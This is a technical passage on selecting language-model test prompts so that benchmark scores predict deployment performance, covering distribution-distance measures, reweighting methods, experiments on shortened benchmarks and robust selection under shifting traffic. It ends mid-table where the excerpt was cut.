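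Leaks can also influence which tests an evaluator selects. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) simulated a leak by raising some models' scores on one of the subject tests in MMLU, a large exam-style benchmark, then reran several rules for selecting a small, informative group of tests. In the strongest simulation, the inflated test rose from 57th place to a median of 10th under a rule that favors tests whose results are hard to predict from the others. It fell from 3rd place to a median of 14th under facility location, a close relative of the k-median approach. Rules that use only the text of the prompts would neither favor nor avoid leaked items.

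### What random sampling adds

The filtered test was wrong by 32 points. If 500 requests are instead drawn at random from the same traffic, the share of hard requests will be within 4.4 points of one half in 95 percent of draws, even though nobody has labeled any request as hard. The score will have a standard error of 2.2 points, which includes the error from drawing too many or too few hard requests.

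If the filtered test also has 500 prompts, the usual formula gives a standard error of 1.7 points and a 95 percent confidence interval from about 15 to 21 percent. This interval is narrower than the random sample's, but it misses the true value of 50 percent by about 29 points.

Hand-picked sets also tend to contain groups of similar prompts, written from one template or paraphrased from one another. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, by Bandana Kaur of APIsec Research Labs, applies a standard correction from survey statistics. If a test has groups of m prompts, and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group, then n prompts provide about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the 520 prompts of AdvBench would count as about 153 independent prompts. The correction widens the confidence interval but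 doesn't move its center closer to the deployment score.

A random draw supports conclusions only about the source it came from. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) first tested models on three of the 162 legal tasks in LegalBench, chosen because they matched a suspected weakness in applying rules with several conditions. As a check, it then drew six tasks at random from the 153 it had not yet used, fixing the selection before anyone read the descriptions. Most of the six involved classifying a single clause or post rather than applying a multi-part rule. The random tasks represent LegalBench better, but a law firm's requests may resemble neither group.

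*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) asks researchers to justify how they chose benchmark problems and to discuss how a nonrandom choice affects their conclusions. Many benchmark papers don't even address chance variation. Of the 445 benchmarks Bean and colleagues reviewed, only 16.0 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

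### Safety benchmarks and ordinary traffic

Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with the 9,089 user queries on two measures besides the embedding similarities given earlier. The queries come from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

| Measure | Among benchmark prompts | Between benchmarks and user queries |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity of sentence embeddings | 0.19 | 0.055 |
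| Average similarity of word use (TF-IDF) | 0.18 | 0.057 |
| Sliced Wasserstein distance | 0.014 to 0.022, from one benchmark to the other | 0.014 to 0.020 |

Benchmark prompts are more than three times as similar to one another as to the logged queries, partly because the benchmarks are about one subject. Recipe requests in the same logs are real traffic, and they would also be more similar to one another than to the logs as a whole.

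In the 384 coordinates of Kaur's embedding model, moving an entire test set by 0.4 units in one direction gives a sliced distance of only about 0.016, so the tiny distances here don't show that the sets of prompts are close. Their relative sizes are more informative. AdvBench and HarmBench are as far from each other as they are from the ordinary queries, and Kaur concludes that the two benchmarks don't converge on a common picture of deployment. These distances also give no reason to treat a result on AdvBench as better evidence about HarmBench's prompts than about ordinary queries.

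Kaur also argues that a clean result on one distribution places no limit on the harm rate on another. A region of prompts could contain almost none of the test prompts but almost all of the deployment traffic. A model that answered harmfully everywhere in that region and nowhere else would very likely give no harmful answers on the test, but nearly all of its answers in deployment would be harmful. To rule out this case, an evaluator needs an assumption that connects the model's behavior on the two distributions, which Kaur calls a linking assumption.

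The Lipschitz condition is such an assumption, but it doesn't help much with rare harms. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 independent prompts, its harm rate on prompts of that kind is below 0.57 percent with 95 percent confidence. Even if the evaluator could show that L · (W1 + η) is at most 0.1, which would be a good result for an embedding, the harm rate in deployment could still be as high as 10.6 percent. To certify a rate below 1 percent, the evaluator would need L · (W1 + η) to be under half a percentage point.

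These measurements don't cover malicious traffic. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to measure its distance from the test prompts, and thinks building one is more urgent than enlarging the benchmarks.

### Capability benchmarks and ordinary traffic

Comparable distances for capability benchmarks are hard to find. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) comes closest. It uses a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal activity into thousands of recognizable concepts, and scores how well a benchmark covers each one. In prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models, step-by-step mathematical explanations were among the best-covered concepts and discussions of factual accuracy among the worst. An evaluator can use these scores to find missing subjects, but they don't measure how far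 a benchmark is from a company's traffic, where a concept the benchmark rarely covers may be just as rare.

In *Consistent and Distinctive*, Kjorvezir, Djukanović and colleagues (2026) look for a subset of benchmark questions that covers the embedding space evenly. They want to avoid having too many similar questions, for example about chemistry, which would favor models that are good at chemistry. Embeddings can reveal this imbalance, though they can't reveal hidden difficulty. However, if half of the company's requests are about chemistry, covering the space evenly is the wrong target for a deployment forecast.

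The best available evidence on hidden differences is one model's scores on several prompt collections, broken down by subject. *Intelligence per Watt* (2025) tested GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on real chatbot conversations from WildChat and on multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA. It sorted the prompts from all three collections into the same set of occupational categories.

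| Category | WildChat | MMLU-Pro | SuperGPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 93.4% | 90.6% | 72.8% |
| Architecture and engineering | 90.0% | 73.2% | 51.6% |
| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 88.9% | 78.8% | 48.0% |
| Transportation and material moving | 91.1% | 66.7% | 44.9% |

The WildChat scores aren't directly comparable with the others, because a language model judged the replies. The two exam benchmarks have the same format, but the model's scores on them differ by 22 points in engineering and 31 in healthcare. An evaluator who matched each benchmark to a company's traffic by occupational category would report a W1 of zero both times, yet at least one of the two engineering scores would be wrong for that traffic by 11 points or more. If the evaluator also recorded finer topics, they would explain part of the gap, since "engineering" covers many subjects.

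### Weighting the scores after the test

An evaluator who already has graded answers can try to correct for the mismatch by giving some prompts more weight than others. The usual method is *importance weighting*, which requires the test scores and the covariates of both the test prompts and a sample of requests. Each prompt's weight is the density of the traffic at that prompt's covariates divided by the density of the test at the same point. To estimate this ratio, the evaluator can train a classifier to tell requests from test prompts, using equal numbers of each. If the classifier gives a prompt a probability p of being a request, the weight is p / (1 − p). The forecast is the weighted average score.

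Suppose 60 percent of requests are coding questions, 30 percent ask for summaries and 10 percent ask for translations. The model succeeds on 50, 90 and 50 percent of them, respectively, so its true score is 62 percent. The test is 90 percent coding questions and 10 percent summaries, and its plain average is 54 percent. Importance weighting counts each coding question 0.6 / 0.9 = 0.67 times and each summary 0.3 / 0.1 = 3 times. These weights account for only 90 percent of the traffic, because the test has no translations. Rescaling them to cover all of it gives a forecast of 63 percent. This is much closer to the true score than 54 percent, but it relies on the unstated assumption that the model does as well on translations as on the average of everything else.

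Reygner and Touboul (2020), in *Reweighting samples under covariate shift using a Wasserstein distance criterion*, weight each test prompt by the share of requests nearest to it, which avoids dividing by the test's density. They prove that these weights minimize the Wasserstein distance between the weighted test and the requests. The same weights are optimal for W1 and W2, so an evaluator can use them for both an average and a profile. The weighted average equals the average we would get by giving each request the score of its nearest test prompt.

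This method always produces an answer, even if no request has exactly the same covariates as a test prompt. In the example, if translations are closer to summaries than to coding questions, summaries represent 40 percent of the traffic. The forecast is 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 90, or 66 percent, which is 4 points too high. If translations are 2 units from the nearest summary, a W1 of 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 remains. Importance weighting gave a better forecast only because the score it implied for translations happened to be closer to the true score.

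More test prompts from the same source wouldn't remove that distance. Reygner and Touboul show that, as both samples grow, it approaches the average distance from a request to the region that the test's source covers. This limit is zero only if that region contains all of the traffic. The advantage of the Wasserstein weights is that the evaluator can measure the remaining distance and multiply it by L.

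Both methods can also make the forecast noisier. If 30 percent of requests resemble only 10 of the 500 test prompts, each of those 10 gets 3 percent of the total weight, and the other 490 share 70 percent. The squared weights add up to 0.01, so the weighted average is about as precise as a plain average of 1 / 0.01 = 100 prompts, and its standard error can be as large as 5 points. An evaluator can reduce the noise by spreading each request's weight over its k nearest test prompts, but the more distant prompts match the request less well.

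Weights can undo selection on difficulty only if the evaluator knows each prompt's chance of having entered the test. Survey statisticians weight each unit by the inverse of that chance, a method called Horvitz-Thompson weighting. Bouyamourn uses the same idea to model a list of candidate sites that overrepresents some kinds of site, where a site's chance of being listed depends on its observed covariates. In the filtering example, a prompt's chance depended on whether the older model failed it. An evaluator who kept every failed prompt and a random tenth of the passed ones could count each passed prompt ten times. The newer model scores 18 percent on the failed prompts and 82 percent on the passed ones. Each kind made up half of the original pool, so the weighted average would be 50 percent, the correct value. If the evaluator discards every prompt that the older model passed, those prompts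 have no chance of entering the test, and weighting cannot correct for their absence.

### Adding a model of the scores

Another option is to predict the score on every request and use the test only to correct the predictions. Let ĝ(x) be the predicted score on prompt x. The forecast is the average of ĝ over the requests, plus the weighted average of (actual score − ĝ) over the test prompts. Without weights, the correction is right on average only if the average prediction error is the same in the test and the traffic. Hand-picked prompts don't ensure this, as a random sample of the traffic would.

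In the example, suppose ĝ is 45 percent for coding, 85 percent for summaries and 55 percent for translations. Its average over the traffic is 58 percent. The model does 5 points better than predicted on both kinds of test prompt, so the corrected forecast is 63 percent, 1 point above the truth. Weighting the raw scores by nearest neighbor gave 66 percent. The improvement comes entirely from the prediction for translations, which we couldn't check with the test. If ĝ had been 85 percent for translations, the corrected forecast would have been 66 percent again.

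OTROPE, Xiang and colleagues' method for evaluating a newer model with human grades of an older model's answers, combines such a correction with Wasserstein weights. Its predictor is a group of small language models. The experiments estimated how often people preferred a model's answers to those of its opponents. The table gives the average error of that estimate in percentage points.

| Method | GPT-4, Chatbot Arena data | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, RewardBench 2 data |
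|---|---|---|
| Human grades with importance weights | 41.4 | 27.3 |
| Predictions, unweighted correction | 8.6 | 13.9 |
| Predictions, importance-weighted correction | 8.8 | 12.5 |
| Predictions, Wasserstein-weighted correction (OTROPE) | 4.9 | 10.3 |

OTROPE had the smallest error in both cases, but its lead in the second is uncertain because its error there had a standard deviation of 7.7 points across only ten repetitions. Importance weights alone did badly. Xiang and colleagues attribute this kind of failure to weak overlap between the two sets of answers, which leaves most of the weights close to zero.

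They also tested the two parts of the method separately, on a mixture of answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and people. With 1,600 human grades, the predictions alone were off by 25.6 points, the Wasserstein-weighted human grades alone by 25.8, and the two combined by 7.1. Their explanation, suggested earlier, is that a good grader's errors vary more smoothly than the scores themselves. The weights hardly matter if the grader is nearly perfect.

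In Xiang and colleagues' setup, both models answer prompts from the same distribution and only the answers differ, so the results don't show that the method would work for moving from test prompts to traffic. To adapt it, an evaluator would run the new model on logged requests, have language models grade all the answers, and use human grades on the test prompts to correct those graders. This would provide some direct evidence about the traffic. But the proof that the weighted correction works requires the test to cover every region where the traffic lies. If the graders are too lenient about translations and the test contains none, the correction can't account for that leniency.

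None of these methods corrects for selection on hidden difficulty if it uses only the topic. In the filtering example, the test already matches the traffic on topic, so importance weights and Wasserstein weights give every prompt the same weight on average, and the forecast stays at 18 percent. Adding a predictor doesn't help, even if ĝ correctly predicts 50 percent for every topic. The test scores are 32 points lower than predicted, so the correction subtracts 32 points and changes the correct forecast of 50 percent to 18 percent. A predictor that could identify hard prompts from their text would avoid this error, but then the evaluator could also record difficulty as a covariate, and it would no longer be hidden.

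## Tests on shortened language-model benchmarks

Most experiments on choosing prompts by distance try to shorten a benchmark, or a suite of benchmarks, without changing models' scores much. This is an easier goal than forecasting deployment scores. The full benchmark stands in for deployment traffic, and researchers already have every model's answers to it, so they can measure the error in each shortened version's scores.

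### Facility location on 35 benchmarks

Yao and colleagues collected answers from 18 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to 61,498 prompts from 35 benchmarks of tool use, coding, instruction following, knowledge and math. They then used facility location to pick between 70 and 200 prompts, aiming to maximize the average similarity between each prompt in the pool and its nearest selected prompt. They measured similarity using only text embeddings. They tuned one setting, the number of neighbors used in the comparison, on 12 of the models and measured errors on the other six. They did this three times, so that each model was held out once.

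The table gives the average relative error within a capability. A model that truly scores 50 percent in coding and gets 43 percent on the short test has a relative error of 0.14.

| Selection rule | 80 prompts | 120 prompts | 160 prompts | 200 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facility location, text embeddings | 0.141 | 0.139 | 0.127 | 0.113 |
| Random | 0.213 | 0.179 | 0.175 | 0.174 |
| k-means clusters, text embeddings | 0.254 | 0.217 | 0.180 | 0.141 |
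| Smallest maximum distance, text embeddings | 0.290 | 0.241 | 0.183 | 0.150 |
| Best correlated with overall scores | 0.486 | 0.456 | 0.480 | 0.469 |
| Hardest prompts | 0.692 | 0.683 | 0.681 | 0.684 |

For a model with a true score of 50 percent, facility location with 80 prompts is off by about 7 points and random selection by about 11. The standard errors of the two results, which come from only three groups of models, are 0.030 and 0.022, so the gap is about twice its own standard error. Facility location also did better at the other three sizes, but those results use the same models and prompts and add little independent evidence.

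A short test can estimate the overall score accurately but still give inaccurate scores for individual capabilities. One competing rule, which favors sets of prompts that differ from one another, had an overall relative error of 0.048 with 200 prompts, slightly better than facility location's 0.053. Its average error within a capability was 0.202, but it overestimated some capabilities and underestimated others, so these errors partly canceled in the overall score.

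Picking the hardest prompts failed because it makes scores too low, as does filtering a benchmark for questions that models fail. The hardest prompts gave a relative error of 0.69, so a model that truly scores 60 percent would appear to score about 19 percent. Adding more prompts doesn't help, because they are also unusually hard. Choosing the prompts whose results correlate best with models' overall scores did somewhat better but was still far worse than picking prompts at random. Yao and colleagues found that both rules tend to take their prompts from a single benchmark.

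The k-center rule, which minimizes the largest distance, fails in a different way, because it adds the prompt farthest from everything selected so far at each step and so picks outliers early. It did worse than random selection with 80 prompts but slightly better with 200, when enough prompts were left for the ordinary parts of the pool. This fits the theory, since W1 depends on the average distance, which a few remote prompts hardly affect.

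K-means selection did worse than random selection at three of the four sizes. It groups the prompts into clusters with a small average squared distance to their centers, then selects the prompt nearest each center. For embeddings of length one, the squared distance between two prompts is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, so k-means and facility location have nearly the same objective. The standard errors for k-means are large, but because the objectives are so similar, something other than the average distance probably contributed to facility location's lead.

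### Spreading prompts across benchmarks

Stratification could be part of the explanation. Yao and colleagues set the similarity between prompts from different benchmarks to zero, so a coding prompt could never represent a math prompt. They also averaged scores over benchmarks and left out any benchmark with no selected prompts. This puts a simple random draw at a disadvantage. A draw of 80 from the whole pool would contain about 16 of MMLU-Pro's 12,032 prompts, while a benchmark with 30 problems would appear in only about 4 percent of draws.

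A random sample stratified by benchmark would be a fairer baseline, but it wasn't included. If it spread 200 prompts evenly, each of the five capabilities would get about 40. For a model with a true score of 50 percent, the average relative error would then be at most about 0.13, not far from facility location's 0.113. When Yao and colleagues reran facility location without the restriction, it still clearly beat random selection. But Torti and colleagues found that a prompt's nearest neighbors in an embedding come mostly from its own benchmark, so the unrestricted version probably also spread its prompts across benchmarks.

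The *Scales++* experiments do include a stratified random baseline. Bean and colleagues rate each item's demands on 16 dimensions, reduce the 16 dimensions to three, cluster the items and test the item nearest the center of each cluster. They average the results, weighted by cluster size, and combine this average with predictions for the untested items. They estimate scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a collection of six benchmarks with 28,659 items, for the 95 newest of 395 models. Errors are in percentage points.

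| Share of items | Number of items | Stratified random | Scales++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | about 72 | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| 0.5% | about 143 | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| 1% | about 287 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| 2% | about 573 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Scales++ was a point better with 72 items but had no advantage with 143. Its advantage lasted longer on Humanity's Last Exam, where Bean and colleagues tested six frontier models. With 1 percent of the questions, about 25, Scales++ had an error of 3.5 points, compared with 5.3 for random selection. With 2 percent, the errors were 2.9 and 3.2 points, respectively.

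Bean and colleagues also compared clustering algorithms. The k-medoids method, which searches for the items with the smallest average distance to all the others, had an average error of 3.3 points, compared with 4.1 for k-means selection. This is some of the most direct support for the k-median objective, but the distances were between ratings of difficulty and knowledge, and a general text embedding may not work as well.

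Text embeddings helped little within a single benchmark when Wang and colleagues used them as a baseline for EffiEval. The researchers clustered questions by their embeddings and tested models on 100 questions from each of four benchmarks. The table gives the average error over 17 models, again in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Random | Clusters of text embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (math) | 2.88 | 2.76 |
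| ARC (science) | 2.88 | 2.78 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 3.35 | 3.30 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 3.59 | 4.59 |

This agrees with the evidence from routing, where closeness within a topic barely predicted similar difficulty on one of the two collections. In *Are We Testing Too Much?*, a survey of 119 papers on shortening benchmarks, Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026) similarly warn that items can look diverse in an embedding and still test similar abilities. Embeddings seem to help mainly by sorting prompts into kinds, so they may add little for an evaluator who already has labels for those kinds.

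### Preserving a ranking or a score

EffiEval selects questions that together activate as many different neurons as possible in one model, without using text distance. It is meant to preserve the full benchmark's ranking of models. Wang and colleagues score it by Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the short test orders every pair of models as the full benchmark does and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. With 100 GSM8K questions, tau was 0.959 for EffiEval and 0.874 for random selection, so EffiEval ordered about 98 percent of pairs correctly and random selection about 94 percent.

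But the same 100 questions gave less accurate scores than a random sample, with an average error of 4.07 points against 2.88. The error can be much larger when a different model supplies the neurons. The 2,082 MMLU questions selected using Qwen2.5-7B's neurons gave an average error of 10.85 points, compared with 0.94 for the same number of random questions. Wang and colleagues note that some of the selected questions were relatively easy.

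They consider absolute scores unnecessary because a score depends on the mix of questions in the benchmark. That may be reasonable for a leaderboard, but a company that needs a 60 percent success rate on its own mix of requests has to know the absolute score.

Kjorvezir and colleagues also aim to preserve model rankings. They link pairs of prompts in a graph and look for a maximum independent set, which is the largest set of prompts with no links between them. For 66 models on four benchmarks, the rank correlation with the full benchmark was 0.992 after they removed 37 to 45 percent of the prompts, and 0.905 with about 70 prompts left. The paper describes the selected prompts as diverse, but its formal definition links prompts that are at least a certain distance apart, so a set without links would consist of prompts that are close together. It is unclear whether the selection that produced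 these correlations favored diverse or similar prompts.

Their results also lack a random baseline, which would have been hard to beat. The 0.992 came from using, on average, 429 of about 750 prompts per benchmark. A random sample of that size would have a standard error of at most 1.6 points, while the models' scores range over at least 38 points on every benchmark, so most pairs of models would keep their order.

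Short tests are less reliable at ranking models with similar scores. Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, measured how far apart two models must be for a short test to order them correctly at least 80 percent of the time. With ten MMLU-Pro questions, none of the methods they tested could reliably order models less than 3.5 points apart. With about 250 questions, the methods could order models 2 points apart, but random sampling did about as well as the other methods. A company comparing two versions of its own model is often looking for a difference of that size.

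### Learning from past models' answers

The best-known earlier methods measure distance between questions by how past models answered them. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) describes one such method, anchor points, which clusters questions that the same models tend to get right or wrong. It tests the central question of each cluster and weights the result by the cluster's size. *tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) instead clusters questions by features from item response theory. It reported that 100 well-chosen questions were enough to accurately estimate a model's score on the 14,000 questions in MMLU.

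These features depend on which models supplied the answers. When Yao and colleagues fitted them to different groups of 12 models, the correlation between the resulting similarities ranged from 0.30 to 0.92, depending on the benchmark. Facility location with these features had an overall relative error of 0.141 at 80 prompts, almost three times its error with text embeddings. At 200 prompts, the two kinds of features gave about the same error within capabilities.

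A new model that is better than its predecessors causes a more serious problem. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) tested 11 methods on 19 benchmarks. One experiment divided the models at random into past and new ones. Another used the weakest half as past models and the top 30 percent as new ones. The table shows average errors in percentage points.

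| Method | New models similar to past ones | New models stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 50 random questions | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Anchor points, 50 questions | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| tinyBenchmarks, 50 questions | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Regression on 50 random questions | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Average of 100 random questions | 3.3 | 3.1 |

When the new models were stronger, both anchor points and tinyBenchmarks did worse than a plain average over randomly chosen questions. Regression, which learns from past models how answers to the 50 questions relate to the full score, went from the best method in the table to the worst. Bowyer and colleagues found that adding regression improved both anchor points and tinyBenchmarks, but Zhang and colleagues saw regression fail when the new models were stronger, which is the situation an evaluator faces when testing a new frontier model.

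One method kept a small advantage with stronger models; its error was 4.0 points. It is a corrected forecast, like those in the previous section, that bases its predictions on past models' results and corrects them with a random sample. Testing 100 random questions was still more accurate than any of the methods with 50.

### From a benchmark to deployment traffic

Each of these experiments tries to reproduce a benchmark's score or ranking from a subset of that same benchmark, which is how Ling and colleagues define the goal of the field. There is no distribution shift, and a prompt and its stand-in have passed through the same filters and usually share a source, format and grading method. The hidden differences that make up η are therefore probably much smaller than they are between a benchmark and real traffic. In the earlier example of a filtered test, a short version could reproduce the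 model's 18 percent exactly and still be 32 points below the model's true deployment score.

Yauney and colleagues came a little closer to testing on a new target. They split each benchmark in half at random, selected questions from one half and predicted how models would rank on the other. Selections from whole benchmarks did almost as well on the new half, so the methods hadn't merely adapted to particular questions. But because the split was random, the distributions of the two halves differed only by chance.

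Kjorvezir and colleagues argue that a lower rank correlation with the full benchmark can be desirable if that benchmark has too many questions of one kind. But without an outside target, nobody can tell whether a subset that ranks models differently from the full benchmark is better or worse.

None of these studies selects prompts to match real traffic and then checks the scores against results in deployment. As a first step, researchers could use data like Yao and colleagues' and treat one benchmark as the traffic. They would remove it and any near-duplicates, such as last year's edition, from the pool, then choose 200 prompts from the remaining benchmarks to match its embeddings. Repeating this for all 35 benchmarks would show how often a smaller distance goes with a smaller error when the prompts come from a different source than the traffic.

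The full experiment needs a product with logs and a pool of prompts from other sources. Researchers would draw two separate random samples from the same month of traffic, one for planning the test and one of 2,000 requests for estimating each model's true success rate. They would run ten or more models on those 2,000 requests, with the product's usual instructions and tools, and have people grade the answers. Each estimate would have a standard error of at most 1.1 percentage points.

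Next, the researchers would choose sets of 200 prompts from the pool by three rules: the smallest W1 distance to the planning sample, a simple random draw, and a random draw with the same mix of topics as the traffic. The same people would grade all the answers without knowing which rule had picked each prompt. The comparison with the topic-matched draw matters most, because the benchmark results suggest that much of the gain comes from matching the mix of topics. The researchers could also repeat the selection with different parts of the pool to produce sets at many distances, then check whether closer sets had smaller errors.

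When ten models are tested on the same prompts, their estimated scores tend to be wrong in the same direction. One product would therefore provide little more than one independent result, so the experiment would need several products. If the W1 sets and the topic-matched sets both gave scores that were too low by about the same amount for every model, the likely cause would be an unrecorded difference between the pool and the traffic. The researchers would then need to add different prompts to the pool, or record the feature that differs, before a better selection rule could help.

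## Selecting prompts when traffic will change

A test set that matches today's traffic perfectly may still be far from next quarter's. Call today's traffic Q₀ and the future traffic Q₁. Wasserstein distances obey the triangle inequality:

W1(Q₁, S) ≤ W1(Q₀, S) + W1(Q₀, Q₁).

To see why, consider the optimal plan from Q₁ to Q₀ followed by the optimal plan from Q₀ to S. Together they make a plan from Q₁ to S, and the optimal direct plan can't have a larger average distance. If the test is 0.5 units from today's traffic and the traffic then moves 0.3 units, the future distance is at most 0.8. With L = 0.05, the bound on the bias rises from 2.5 points to 4. If the traffic moves toward the test prompts, the distance could instead fall to 0.2.

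### How much AI use changes

Researchers from OpenAI and Harvard classified about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. The first four rows of the table come from their paper, as reported by Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Study*, beSpacific's *How People Use ChatGPT* and the blog Sex, Drugs and Economics (2025). The last two rows describe Anthropic's Claude and come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* and Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 Report* (2026).

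| Share of use | Before | After | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT: writing | 36% | 24% | About a year |
| ChatGPT: seeking information | 14% | 24% | About a year |
| ChatGPT: technical help, among work messages | 18% | just over 10% | July 2024 to July 2025 |
| ChatGPT: messages unrelated to work | 53% | more than 70% | During the study |
| Claude.ai: ten most common tasks | 24% | 19% | Three months to February 2026 |
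| Claude: personal use | about 35% | just under 50% | Weekdays to weekends |

Since writing lost 12 percentage points, at least 12 percent of the traffic moved to other topics within about a year. If those topics are at least 1 unit from writing, W1 between the two years is at least 0.12. The effect on a score may still be small. If a model succeeds on 90 percent of writing requests and 75 percent of the requests that replaced them, its overall success rate falls by 1.8 points.

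The weekly swing in personal use is about as large as the yearly change in writing. An evaluator who samples logs only from Monday to Friday would therefore start with the wrong mix, even if usage were stable from month to month. Usage can also vary by season. On April 14, 2026, the day before the US filing deadline, tax-related conversations with Claude were eight times as common as on an average day in May. They dropped sharply on April 16.

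Topic shares can also stay the same when people change how they work with a model. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that most use of Claude had been conversational a year earlier, but that sessions increasingly consisted of long tasks that Claude carries out as an agent. The median chat that produces a blog post has 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produces one has a single human prompt. An evaluator who records only the topic would put both at the same point, so if users moved from one way of working to the other, W1 would not change and the whole shift would be part of η, the term for hidden features.

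The people using these products are changing too. In France and Czechia, the share of ChatGPT messages from users aged 35 or older rose by more than ten percentage points in a year, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). Traffic can also move between products. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 Report* (2026) found that coding tasks were moving from the Claude.ai chat interface to automated workflows in the company's API, which other programs use to call the model.

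These figures all come from very large, general-purpose products. Traffic to an assistant that answers questions about insurance may change much less, or it may change a great deal in one week when the company adds a new kind of policy.

### An adversary with a budget

Robust selection treats the choice of prompts as a game. The evaluator chooses S. An imaginary adversary sees the choice and moves the traffic to wherever the test represents it worst, as long as the new traffic is within W1 distance ρ of today's. The evaluator looks for the set with the smallest worst case:

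min over S of [max over Q₁ with W1(Q₀, Q₁) ≤ ρ of W1(Q₁, S)].

This precaution does not change which prompts the evaluator should pick if the adversary can place requests anywhere in an unbounded space.

Let the adversary take a small share ε of the traffic from some point x₀ and move it a distance of ρ/ε. This uses exactly the budget, ρ. Let D be the largest distance from x₀ to any test prompt, and consider the cheapest plan from the new traffic to S. Each of the requests that the adversary moved has to travel at least ρ/ε − D to reach a test prompt. If we put these requests back at x₀ and keep their destinations, they travel at most D each, and we have a plan from Q₀ to S. That plan costs at least W1(Q₀, S). The plan we started with costs more by at least ε(ρ/ε − 2D), so

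W1(Q₁, S) ≥ W1(Q₀, S) + ρ − 2εD.

The last term vanishes as ε shrinks, and by the triangle inequality the distance can't exceed W1(Q₀, S) + ρ. The worst case is therefore W1(Q₀, S) + ρ for every S. With ρ = 0.4, two sets at distances of 0.3 and 0.5 from today's traffic have worst cases of 0.7 and 0.9, so the closer set is still better. Bouyamourn gives an error bound with the same sum in the November 2025 version of the site-selection paper. Increasing ρ there makes the bound more conservative but doesn't change its minimizer.

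The adversary's strategy is also harmless in practice. With ρ = 0.4 and ε = 0.0001, one request in 10,000 moves 4,000 units away. Because scores lie between 0 and 100 percent, this can change the average by at most 0.01 percentage points, however far the request moves.

### Bounded spaces and observed points

Developers usually scale text embeddings to length 1, so no two prompts are more than 2 units apart and the adversary can't send a few requests thousands of units away. The best selection then depends on where the space ends, and may also depend on ρ. Suppose requests can be anywhere from 100 to 500 words long, and the adversary's budget is large enough for any shift. In the worst case, every request is at one end of the range. A test does best against this if its prompts average 300 words, because it is then 2 units from either end. The 220-word average of the traffic in the opening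 example no longer affects the choice.

The other way to restrain the adversary is to let it use only points that the evaluator has already observed. The company's requests have 100 or 500 words, and 30 percent are long. These lengths are 4 units apart, so with ρ = 2 the adversary can move up to half of the requests, which lets it raise the long share to 80 percent or cut it to zero. A test that matches today's 30 percent could end up 0.5 × 4 = 2 units from the traffic. A test with 40 percent long prompts starts 0.4 units from today's traffic but would end up at most 1.6 units away. If the adversary could use any point on an unbounded line, the 40 percent test could end up 2.4 units away and the 30 percent test only 2, so the evaluator should keep the 30 percent test.

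Bouyamourn's 2025 version confines the adversary to observed points in its definition of the game, and its selections change with ρ. In the simulations with 30 candidate sites, the area spanned by the selected sites grew from 1.30 to 6.11 as ρ rose from 0 to 0.7. But an adversary confined to observed points can only change how common each known kind of request is. It can't add a kind that no user has sent yet, such as a request to edit a video.

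A plain W1 radius therefore either leaves the selection unchanged or makes it depend on the edges of the space or the contents of the logs. The evaluator usually knows something more useful, such as that prompts are getting longer or that a new market will open in March.

### Naming the direction of the shift

The September 2026 version of the paper models movement in a named direction in two ways.

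*Translation* moves every request the same distance t in a chosen direction v, so a request at x ends up at x + t·v. Suppose the company plans to attach the user's last email automatically, which will add up to 200 words to every request. A test that matches today's traffic may then be 200 words too short, a distance of 2 units. If the evaluator instead makes every test prompt 100 words longer than today's requests, the test is never more than 1 unit from the traffic. No test can guarantee a smaller distance, because today's traffic and the fully shifted traffic are 2 units apart, and by the triangle inequality any test is at least 1 unit from one of them.

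*Exponential tilting* leaves every request where it is and changes how common it is. A request's new probability is proportional to

qᵢ · exp(θ · v·xᵢ),

where v·xᵢ is the request's score in the chosen direction and θ is the size of the tilt. Let the score be 1 for long requests and 0 for short ones. Each unit of tilt then multiplies the odds that a request is long by e, or about 2.7. Bouyamourn's revised analysis of the Moroccan microcredit data uses tilts of 1 and 2. In the company's traffic, tilts of those sizes would raise the long share from 30 percent to 54 and 76 percent, and the model's success rate would fall from 78 percent to about 68 and 60.

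Translation suits a change that affects everyone's requests, such as longer attachments. Tilting suits a change in who uses the product or what they use it for, such as the rising share of older users in France.

### The cutting-plane algorithm

Even with a named direction, there may be infinitely many future distributions between no shift and the largest one. A *cutting-plane algorithm* avoids listing them all by remembering only the replies that the adversary has actually made. In each round:

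1. The adversary finds the allowed traffic farthest from the current test. This distance is an upper bound on the best achievable worst case, because the evaluator could keep the current test.
2. The algorithm adds that traffic to its list.
3. The evaluator chooses the test with the smallest worst case against everything on the list. This worst case is a lower bound, because the list leaves out some of the adversary's options.
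4. If the two bounds are closer than a tolerance set in advance, the algorithm stops. Otherwise the new test goes into the next round.

The table shows how a game plays out for the company when the tilt can range from 0 to 2, so that the long share can range from 30 to 76 percent.

| Round | Long prompts in the test | Adversary's reply: long requests | Upper bound | Lower bound after the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
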